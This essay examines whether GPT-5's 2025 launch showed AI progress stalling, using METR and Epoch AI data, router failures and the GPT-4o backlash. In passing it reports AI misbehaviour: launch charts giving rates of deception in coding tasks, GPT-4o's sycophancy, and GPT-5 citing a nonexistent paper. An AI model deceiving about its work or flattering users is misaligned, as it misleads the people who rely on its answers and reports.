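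A later version of the paper partly addresses the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two much larger open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles, and these scored 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations. But the fine-tuning may have made the models less flexible. After training only on two-step puzzles, both scored zero on one-step puzzles, even though they had just learned to do each step as part of a pair. That looks more like a learned tendency to take two steps than an inability to take one. The failures were also easy to fix in the small models, which quickly learned an unseen kind of puzzle when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

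The experiments show that convincing intermediate steps don't prove that a model has learned a rule. They cannot establish how often GPT-5 would be asked questions unlike anything in its training data, because OpenAI does not publish that data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for commercial models generally. Marcus had more direct evidence from chess, where Mathieu Acher, whom he relies on for such tests, found that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules, even though the rules and many recorded games are freely available in writing.

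A year later, researchers were still arguing, but now about whether the models really reason. Everyone interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) agreed that reasoning models produce significant and accurate results, and that findings about small models may not carry over to the newest ones. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Subbarao Kambhampati, also at Arizona State, accepted that result. He still thinks the models work by something closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, and his laboratory found that replacing a model's correct working with irrelevant text did not hurt its performance on a formal task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed an earlier critical study by Apple, which Newport had cited, as the result of a quirk in models that were by then obsolete.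 Even if Kambhampati is right about how the models work, his account does not imply a plateau, because a model that gets its answers by some kind of retrieval can still improve quickly.

### Code that passes its tests

Five days after GPT-5's launch, METR published a small study that gave the critics stronger evidence. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The developers had also written tests, which the agent could not see, and its code passed them 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

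METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none could be merged into the project's software without substantial further work. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task.

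In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus cited this study and GPT-5's disappointments to argue that language models "won't lead the way" to AGI. METR claimed much less. Its researchers had made the judgments themselves instead of asking the projects' developers, and they called their repair times very rough. The two projects had unusually strict standards, and the agent used only basic tools. The study also did not test GPT-5.

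METR's follow-up of March 2026, which included GPT-5, used better judges, the maintainers who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgments vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. GPT-5's code was of noticeably lower quality than that of the Anthropic models. METR did not call the rejection rate a fundamental limit, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally get comments and revise.

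Benchmarks overstated how useful the models were, but they could still have correctly measured how fast the models were improving. A plateau would require the maintainers' approvals to level off while test scores kept rising. METR found a hint of this, with approvals rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores. However, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it shrank by more than half when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

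### The distance to AGI

A few hours of using GPT-5 were enough to show that it was not AGI. Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that AGI by 2027 seemed "more and more remote by the day", and he repeated this in *The New York Times* in September. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the situation to the start of the AI winter of the 1980s, when the technology failed to make enough money and the investment bubble burst.

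But Marcus wrote in August that AGI would come eventually, "Maybe in the next decade", and told Newport that new techniques might produce it as early as the 2030s. He objected to how developers were trying to reach it. He wanted them to build systems that keep an explicit model of the world, start out with basic concepts such as time, space and causality, and combine neural networks with the logical rules of older AI, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. LeCun likewise saw no limit for systems that learn from video as well as text. Marcus also pointed to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which the vast majority of academic researchers doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI. These arguments were about one way of building AI, although the headlines were about AI in general.

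Claims that models are far from AGI, or that pure scaling has failed, are weak evidence that progress is slow. Even if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, they may still fall short of AGI for years. A company can also keep making rapid progress after pure scaling has failed if it finds other ways to improve its models. By August 2025, OpenAI had been supplementing scaling with reinforcement learning for reasoning for about a year.

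It is hard to say whose theory later successes support. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides them and checks their output. That combination is similar to the one Marcus recommended. But Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the unit distance problem by its own reasoning, without a proof-checking program.

### From one product to a whole field

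A disappointing product might mean that a whole field has slowed, or only that one company has fallen behind. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that when another laboratory released something better than GPT-5, people would stop saying that AI had hit a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost its lead. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a small step up from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would not necessarily mean that AI progress had stalled.

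Marcus's argument that many companies had tried and failed to produce a leap was stronger than pointing to GPT-5 alone. The leading models of August 2025 were similar in capability, but they could all have been improving quickly. Measuring how fast they were improving requires comparing models released years apart on a test that the newer ones haven't come close to mastering. *New Scientist* did compare the GPT generations, but when asked for Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* which benchmarks he meant, its reporter, Alex Wilkins, named two that left little room for another large jump.

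Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told the *Financial Times* that GPT-5 was consistently mid-tier in his team's tests but cheap and quick, and that AI companies were coming to accept that they were building "infrastructure for products". Several had begun placing engineers inside client companies, which Kapoor thought they wouldn't do if they expected to automate all human work soon. Mowshowitz replied that companies can sell products while pursuing AGI, and that the sales help pay for the research. Kapoor's point counts against the most extreme forecasts, but a company could have good reasons to help its clients even if its models were improving quickly.

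Two quotations in the article seemed to come from people with inside knowledge. One was Altman's remark, at a dinner with reporters, that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better". The *Financial Times* presented this as an admission that OpenAI was reaching some limits, though the same sentence reported his view that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Mowshowitz took him to mean that models had little room to improve at casual conversation but plenty at programming and other demanding work. That reading is more natural because it is the only one in which both halves of the remark make sense. It also fits how people use chatbots, because once a model answers a simple question correctly, a cleverer model can't do much better.

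The other quotation came from Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI until October 2024. The article first quoted him as saying only that it made sense for people to focus on applications over "more abstract ideas like AGI". Brundage then posted the rest of his statement on X. He had added that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly" and that what people could see was "still very limited compared to what's coming". The *Financial Times* restored the missing sentence but, according to Obsolete, did not mention the change in a correction. Mowshowitz thought that by then most of the article's readers had seen the shorter version, in which Brundage seemed to agree with the headline.

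## The view that routing and launch errors hid a good model

Many people complained in launch week that ChatGPT had become worse overnight, which is a separate question from whether AI progress was slowing. Altman partly agreed with them. The day after the release, he wrote that a fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for". In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of early reactions with commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had released "a good (but not great) set of models" and botched the launch. If he was right, some of the people who saw a plateau may have been reviewing a broken product, depending on which of GPT-5's models they had used, and most of them had no way of knowing which it was.

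### Six models under one name

Before GPT-5, paying ChatGPT users chose from a menu that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called this menu a "very confusing mess" at a press briefing. Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they were stuck on GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to choose the model for users.

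According to OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanied the release, ChatGPT had a fast model, gpt-5-main, for most questions and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. A component called the router picked one for each message based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer would need outside tools, and anything the user had written about effort. Typing "think hard about this" was enough to get the reasoning model. Once a user reached the usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

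OpenAI kept training the router after the release, using data on when people switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct. The switching data had a gap, because someone who didn't know about the second model would never switch to it. OpenAI said it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future".

Unlike ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models, had no router. A request for gpt-5 always went to the reasoning model, and the developer set its effort to minimal, low, medium or high. OpenAI sold ChatGPT's fast model separately, as gpt-5-chat-latest, and said it was different from the reasoning model at minimal effort.

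The system card matches each GPT-5 model to an earlier one:

| Earlier model | GPT-5 successor | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Most questions in ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Replaces gpt-5-main at the usage limit |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions in ChatGPT; the main model in the API |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Replaces gpt-5-thinking at the usage limit; also in the API |
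| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | API only |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | Sold to some subscribers as GPT-5 pro |

The release could therefore be an upgrade for one customer and a downgrade for another. People who had used GPT-4o for everything got its successor, plus occasional answers from a much stronger model, while people who had used o3 for everything now got GPT-4o's successor whenever the router classified a question as easy. The arrangement was confusing enough that VentureBeat described it incorrectly, writing that the router chose among regular, mini, nano and pro versions, although nano was only for developers and users had to select pro themselves.

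### What went wrong

On launch day the router, which Altman called the autoswitcher, was "out of commission for a chunk of the day", he wrote on 8 August (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He didn't say in the post how long the outage lasted or how many people it affected. Axios reported that some questions were not reaching the reasoning model, so the users who asked them saw GPT-5 at its weakest.

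Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary, the point at which the router treated a message as hard enough for reasoning. So the router had been making poor choices even when it was running. Mollick found the way it classified problems as hard "somewhat arbitrary", and reported that it chose the easy option about two-thirds of the time. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router could be as difficult as building a recommendation system like Amazon's. Jiaxuan You suspected that GPT-5 sometimes split one question between two models and combined answers that conflicted. He couldn't confirm this, and OpenAI describes the router only as choosing between models.

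ChatGPT did not show which model had answered, so when users posted screenshots of basic mistakes, including a wrong solution to 5.9 = x + 5.11, viewers could not tell whether the fast model, a mini version or the reasoning model had made them. Some of the examples were also unrepresentative. Mowshowitz objected that the data scientist Colin Fraser, whose screenshots spread widely, looked for questions that language models answer especially badly.

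Access to the reasoning model was limited too. OpenAI had sharply cut the number of reasoning requests paying customers could make, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. The cut was temporary, but customers had no reason to expect that. OpenAI's announcement warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, so whatever they typed, some of them probably couldn't have used it in launch week.

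Two charts in the launch livestream were also wrong. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that on the chart for SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. At a glance GPT-5 looked far ahead of o3, but its real lead was under six points. Another chart gave rates of deception in coding tasks as 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that GPT-5's label was corrected to 16.5%, which fits the bars.

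One error made GPT-5 look better than it was, and the other made it look worse than o3 on a test where it was much better, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to mislead. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and said that people had been "working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. OpenAI quickly corrected the charts on its website. People joked that GPT-5 must have drawn them, and the errors were awkward for a company that was presenting the model as unusually reliable, but they didn't affect what the model could do.

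### The revolt over GPT-4o

On launch day, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 the default for everyone who signed in to ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, o3 and the other older models without warning. This decision angered users more than any other.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Some people had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others had lost something more like a companion. One user, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Another user, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had talked to GPT-4o to keep calm during rocket attacks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon received many private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and thought GPT-4o had clearly written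 a lot of them.

Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work.

GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, and OpenAI noted that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said the user revolt was what he would expect if OpenAI had made progress against sycophancy and manipulation. On that reading, some of the anger came from an improvement in the model.

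Routing and launch errors can't be the whole explanation, though. One Reddit user resented the assumption that people only missed GPT-4o's praise, and said it had been better for creative work. Mowshowitz, who disliked GPT-4o, chose GPT-5's answer 11 times and GPT-4o's 9 times in side-by-side comparisons, and often found the two answers essentially the same. Twenty comparisons are too few to rank the models, but his experience suggests that gpt-5-main was not much of an advance on everyday questions, even when everything worked.

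### The repairs

Altman announced most of the repairs on 8 August. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, would get doubled usage limits and could go back to GPT-4o. ChatGPT would show which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. The next day OpenAI moved the reasoning model and GPT-5 pro into the main menu, and users could see which model had answered by hovering over a button. On 10 August Altman said that paying users would get 3,000 reasoning messages a week. OpenAI called the increase temporary, and anyone who used all 3,000 would move to gpt-5-thinking-mini.

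Soon afterwards, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose between three modes. Auto kept the router, Fast always used the fast model and Thinking always used the reasoning model. Paying customers could also turn on older models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 stayed restricted to the most expensive plan because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs".

These changes gave people control again but also brought back the menu the router was supposed to replace. The Decoder remarked that complexity can be shifted but not eliminated. Mowshowitz found that he still had to decide before every question whether to use the reasoning model, just as he had with o3. Many of the fixes were only for paying customers, and by his figure 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

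### How much routing can matter

OpenAI's SWE-bench scores show how much could depend on the router. The launch chart had the wrong bar heights but the right numbers. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, posted a copy of it, in which GPT-5 scores 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it. The chart has o3 at 69.1% and GPT-4o at 30.8%. Suppose that a router sends a share p of the tasks to the reasoning model, without regard to how hard they are, and the rest to the fast model. The expected score, in per cent, is then

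S = 52.8 + 22.1p

If the router sends no tasks to reasoning, GPT-5 scores 52.8%, which is 16.3 points below o3. If it sends half, GPT-5 scores about 64%, still below o3. GPT-5 matches o3 only when the router sends about 74% of tasks (16.3/22.1) to reasoning. A former o3 user could therefore get worse results from GPT-5 at most settings of this router, even though gpt-5-thinking is the better model. A former GPT-4o user would gain 22 points even if the router sent nothing to reasoning.

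A router that could identify hard tasks would do much better. The fast model solves more than half of the tasks, so sending those to the reasoning model gains nothing. A perfect router would send the reasoning model only tasks that it solves and the fast model fails, and would match o3 after sending about 16% of all tasks.

This example shows how routing errors could hide a good model, but it doesn't measure how much they did so in ChatGPT. Few people use ChatGPT to repair open-source software, OpenAI ran the reasoning model at high effort, and its launch documents don't give the router's error rate.

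### What became of the router

The router did bring reasoning to more people. Altman reported soon after the launch that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, saw this as the release's real purpose. They wrote that power users had good reason to be disappointed, because OpenAI had built GPT-5 for the more than 700 million people who used ChatGPT for free. They also expected the router to eventually help OpenAI make money from those users by identifying questions that might lead to a purchase and using more computing power to answer them.

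Some customers had suspected that the router existed to push them onto cheaper models. Altman's figures are evidence against that being the main reason, because sending more free users to a slow, expensive model costs OpenAI money. But OpenAI could spend more on free users while spending less on its heaviest subscribers, and the early cut in reasoning requests looked like a way to save money on those subscribers.

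Even after the increase, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers were not using a reasoning model, so most ordinary users must have based their first opinions of GPT-5 on gpt-5-main rather than on the stronger reasoning model.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing for users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant, a later fast model, unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI told WIRED these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises two further explanations. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED the router had reduced the number of daily users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. The extra reasoning was also expensive. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, and OpenAI said the router might return for everyone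 else once the technology improved.

The rollback also ended a safety measure. When a conversation showed signs of acute distress, the router had been sending it to a reasoning model. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the fast model and began sending some of these conversations to it instead, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. When the company removed the router for free users, it argued that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests than its predecessors.

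If WIRED's source was right, many free users who reached a reasoning model didn't think its answer was worth the wait. They may have been satisfied with the fast model, or they may not have noticed that the slower answer was better. Either way, a router that worked perfectly on 7 August would not have pleased everyone. This complicates the view that the launch hid a good model, which assumes that people would have been happier if they had reached gpt-5-thinking more often.

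OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model users had fought to keep, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. On the same day, it retired the fast and reasoning models of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o. o3 stayed in ChatGPT longer, with a retirement date of 26 August 2026.

Automatic routing gradually became less prominent for paying customers too. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved the automatic option into a settings panel, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). A later version, GPT-5.5 Instant, could still switch to reasoning when a task seemed complex.

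By December 2026, most people who wanted more reasoning had to select it themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a control with levels from Instant to Extra High, plus Pro, though not every plan includes all of them. Users of the free and Go plans have a single option called Think. Business customers still have a setting for automatic reasoning. When a user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol alone handles every level up to Extra High, which is close to the merger OpenAI promised in 2025. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has also been able to start answering while still thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. That should reduce the wait that reportedly drove users away from the router.

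### Which model people were judging

Mowshowitz mainly argued that people used the name GPT-5 for several things. Someone might be reacting to the fast model, the router or the reasoning model, and it often wasn't clear which. The usage limits, the router's behaviour and the availability of GPT-4o also changed within days, so two reviews written in the same week might describe different products. He thought that gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5 pro were substantial upgrades over o3 and o3 Pro, and that many of the bad reviews could plausibly have come from people who used the wrong version.

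Several of the reactions he collected fit this account. The programmer Taelin considered the fast model about as bad as GPT-4o, but said the reasoning model had solved very hard debugging problems that no AI had solved for him before. Eleanor Berger called the reasoning model almost certainly the best AI available and the other one "weirdly bad". Mollick warned that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question might get the best AI available or one of the worst, and that ChatGPT might switch between them mid-conversation. Nabeel Qureshi, however, thought the biggest improvement was from GPT-4o to the new default, and found gpt-5-thinking sometimes better than o3 and sometimes worse.

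There was also evidence of demand. Altman said on 8 August that API traffic had roughly doubled in 24 hours. The code editor Cursor made GPT-5 its default model, and Mowshowitz moved a substantial part of his work from Claude to ChatGPT. But a first-day surge mostly shows that developers wanted to try the new model. When Mowshowitz polled his followers, they were roughly evenly split, and he had expected a release named GPT-5 to win back more customers.

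Developers' opinions are a useful check because the API had no router. Those opinions were also mixed. Ben Hylak called GPT-5 "a fantastic model with the right harness", meaning the software around it, and complained that people had simply swapped it in for Claude and expected it to work. Some Cursor users trusted it more than any earlier model, while others gave up on it because it was slow. Edwin Hayward compared programming with it through the API to a lottery in which a genius answered one request and something barely competent answered the next, at the same price. The router can't have caused that inconsistency, but the effort setting may explain some of it, because Hylak found that GPT-5 behaved like a completely different model at minimal effort.

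Several experts deliberately chose the reasoning model and still saw little progress, which is the most serious problem for this view. The mathematician Daniel Litt tested gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5 pro on problems he had set just beyond the reach of o3 and its rivals. He saw no meaningful improvement over o3, or perhaps a very slight one. On one problem the model found a useful paper that earlier models had missed, but left it out of its answer and cited a paper that didn't exist. Litt had spent only a couple of hours on these tests and said he might not have learned how to get the best from the model. He did find it much better at searching the web, where it found a reference he had been seeking for days. Teknium, a pseudonymous developer of open AI models, tried GPT-5 for several hours and couldn't tell much difference from o3.

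William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that the router was not the core problem. He said each earlier GPT generation had been a massive jump, but "four to five was not noticeably better."

Many of GPT-5's gains over o3 were small even in the launch scores, which did not involve the router. This supports Falcon's view, at least for people who already used the best models. The outage also cannot explain Willison's modest verdict, which he based on two weeks of use before the launch.

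The launch errors explain why so many people thought ChatGPT had got worse and complained so loudly in the first few days, but not why Litt and Teknium were unimpressed. Even if the router had worked from the start, experts would have compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, which they had been using for almost four months.

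## The view that the gains had already arrived in earlier releases

People who switched from o3 to gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 were comparing models released less than four months apart, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come out almost three years apart. Several writers thought this shorter gap explained much of the disappointment. Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-5 "a pretty big advance over GPT-4, but it happened in stages."

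The journalist Garrison Lovely made the fullest case for this view in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote that the critics were "not comparing like with like" because they judged GPT-5 against rivals from the previous few months but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on technology from before the generative AI industry existed. He also thought they had forgotten how limited GPT-4 was. It could handle about 33,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

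Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made the bolder claim that frontier models had improved more between April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was current, and April 2025, when o3 came out, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If he was right, the leap people were waiting for had already happened in models released before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) likewise attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases rather than to a slowdown.

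### Why each step looked smaller

GPT-4 had benefited from unusual timing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it ran on GPT-3.5, which according to Lovely was already almost a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI already had GPT-4, a far more capable model, and released it less than four months later. METR's original estimates put the time horizon of GPT-3.5 at 36 seconds and that of GPT-4 at about five minutes, so ChatGPT's first users saw a roughly ninefold improvement when GPT-4 arrived. People who moved from o3 to GPT-5 had waited about as long and got a 1.5-fold improvement.

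Competition made another surprise of that kind unlikely. After ChatGPT's success, companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. Epoch AI worked out how long each model had held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days, and GPT-5's lasted 61. The median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

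More frequent releases make each step smaller even if the pace of progress stays the same. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the top ECI score rose from 125.8 to 150.0, or about ten points a year. At that rate, a new leader is about ten points better than the previous one if it arrives after a year, but only 1.4 points better if it arrives after seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also observes that jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller. The individual leads are less certain than this pattern, because Epoch AI counts even an increase within the margin of error as a change of leader.

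On launch day Krietzberg gave two reasons for the shift from giant leaps to small gains. Competition was pushing companies to release smaller upgrades more often, and it was getting harder to build anything groundbreaking. Either could explain small gains, so to tell whether progress had slowed, one has to add up the gains and divide by the time they took.

### Epoch AI's comparison of the generations

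Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It used a different set of benchmarks for each step because it could find hardly any that suited all three models. Most tests on which GPT-3 could do anything at all were close to saturation by 2025. For each step, it looked for benchmarks that were widely cited in the field during the period and on which the older model had struggled. For GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME, and the hardest problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements in both steps, with scores on GPQA Diamond, for example, rising from 31% for GPT-4 to 85% for GPT-5.

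One objection to this method is that Epoch AI chose the tests after the fact. A benchmark that became popular because new models were improving on it, and on which the older model did badly, will almost certainly show a large gain. A lack of progress on a task such as writing party invitations would not show up, because no well-known benchmark measures it. Epoch AI said it had tried to be unbiased but called the comparison "a difficult and subjective exercise". The same bias affects both steps, though, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts either gain alone.

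A smaller problem is that Epoch AI had no scores on these three tests for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It used a June 2023 version for two of them and an April 2024 version for the mock AIME. It called the resulting gains a loose lower bound because it assumed that later versions were better. But on its own ECI, the June version scores 121.7 and the March version 125.8. The margins of error overlap, so this order could be wrong, but Epoch AI may have slightly overstated GPT-5's gains on the two tests that used the June version.

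### Why MMLU and HumanEval could not show a second leap

*New Scientist*'s reporter had given Lovely the MMLU and HumanEval scores as examples of GPT-5's smaller gains. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

Neither test had room for another jump of the same size. GPT-5 would have needed to score 128% on MMLU to match GPT-4's 42-point gain, and 134% on HumanEval to match its gain there. GPT-5 gained 26 of the 33 points that remained on HumanEval, cutting the failure rate to a fifth of GPT-4's.

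A formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shows how saturation hides progress. They model a score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When scores are in the middle of the range, a small gain in capability raises them a lot, and when they are close to 0% or 100% the same gain barely shows.

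For MMLU, a score of 44% means that α(C − D) is about −0.24, and 86% means that it is about 1.82, so GPT-4's advance was 2.06 on this scale. A second advance of the same size would bring α(C − D) to 3.88, which corresponds to a score of 98%. That would be a gain of 12 points, compared with 42 for the first advance.

But the models of 2025 didn't reach 98%. Epoch AI gives 93% for o3. Gains in general knowledge may really have been smaller the second time, but benchmarks also contain faulty questions, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. HumanEval had become just as uninformative. The small, older o4-mini had scored 99% on it, more than GPT-5's 93.4%, though few people would have chosen o4-mini for programming in August 2025.

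Percentage points are also a poor unit for the opposite claim. Epoch AI measured its own gains in points and acknowledged that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Lovely pointed out that GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 had solved 65%. That is a huge improvement, but the earlier score was near zero, which left GPT-5 room to gain points through the middle of the test's range, as GPT-4 had on HumanEval.

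### The two steps in doublings

The time horizon has no upper limit of this kind, at least until models outgrow the longest tasks. METR originally estimated it at nine seconds for GPT-3, a little over five minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI used these estimates to calculate that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and found both increases consistent with the long-term trend.

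Lovely got similar figures and conceded that they suggested "a relative slowdown". He mentioned that GPT-5 had taken less time to arrive, but he didn't adjust for it. Since time horizons have grown exponentially, the way to adjust is to count doublings, which are the base-2 logarithm of the improvement:

- GPT-3 to GPT-4: log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 doublings in 33.5 months, or one every 6.5 months
- GPT-4 to GPT-5: log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months

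The pace was therefore about the same, and Lovely had conceded more than he needed to.

The data are not precise enough to support such close agreement. METR's range for GPT-5 was 1 to 4.5 hours, which by itself is consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from five to eight months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also reports that most reasonable changes to the statistical model would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, although usually not beyond the published ranges. The choice of tasks affects the results more than these changes do. The figures are good evidence against a sharp slowdown, but they do not rule out a mild one.

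In January 2026 METR published revised estimates. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR had added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. The revision lowered GPT-4's horizon to about 4 minutes and raised GPT-5's to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, which may be why Epoch AI lists a slightly lower figure for GPT-5. On the January estimates, GPT-5's horizon was more than 50 times GPT-4's, an increase of 5.7 doublings, or one every five months. The revised estimates begin with GPT-4, so they cannot be used to recalculate the earlier step, but they do not make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look slower.

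Progress was very uneven within those 29 months. On the revised estimates, the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 had a horizon of 3 minutes, no better than the original GPT-4. GPT-4o reached 6 minutes in May 2024, and o3 reached 2 hours 1 minute eleven months later. It would have been reasonable to complain in spring 2024 that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at long tasks, but that complaint would have been badly out of date a year later.

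Ball had picked the fastest part of the period. On METR's original estimates, GPT-4 Turbo's horizon was 7 minutes and o3's was 92, a 13-fold improvement, well short of the 36-fold improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the revised estimates, it is about 40-fold. Whether Ball was right depends on which set of tasks one trusts, and he was also talking about how useful the models were, which neither set measures. But both sets show the models improving at least twice as fast in that year as between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

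### Dividing the gain by release

The table shows how OpenAI's main releases contributed to the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The time horizons are METR's original estimates, and the other scores come from Epoch AI. The last row gives GPT-5's share of the total gain, measured in doublings for time horizons.

| Release | 50% time horizon | ECI | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 125.8 | 31% | – |
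| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9 minutes | 129.1 | 49% | 0% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 41 minutes | 142.7 | 76% | 9% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 147.1 | 82% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 150.0 | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-5's share of the gain | 12% | 12% | 6% | 60% |

The increase from 92 minutes to 137 is a little over half a doubling, or about one-eighth of the total doublings. The other seven-eighths had come by the time OpenAI released o3. The ECI, which is calculated differently, shows the same pattern. Its largest increase came with o1 and accounts for more than half of the gain.

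GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4 and 113 days after o3, so it brought about an eighth of the improvement in the last eighth of the time. An o3 user who found it a small step was right about its size, which was roughly what average progress would produce in less than four months.

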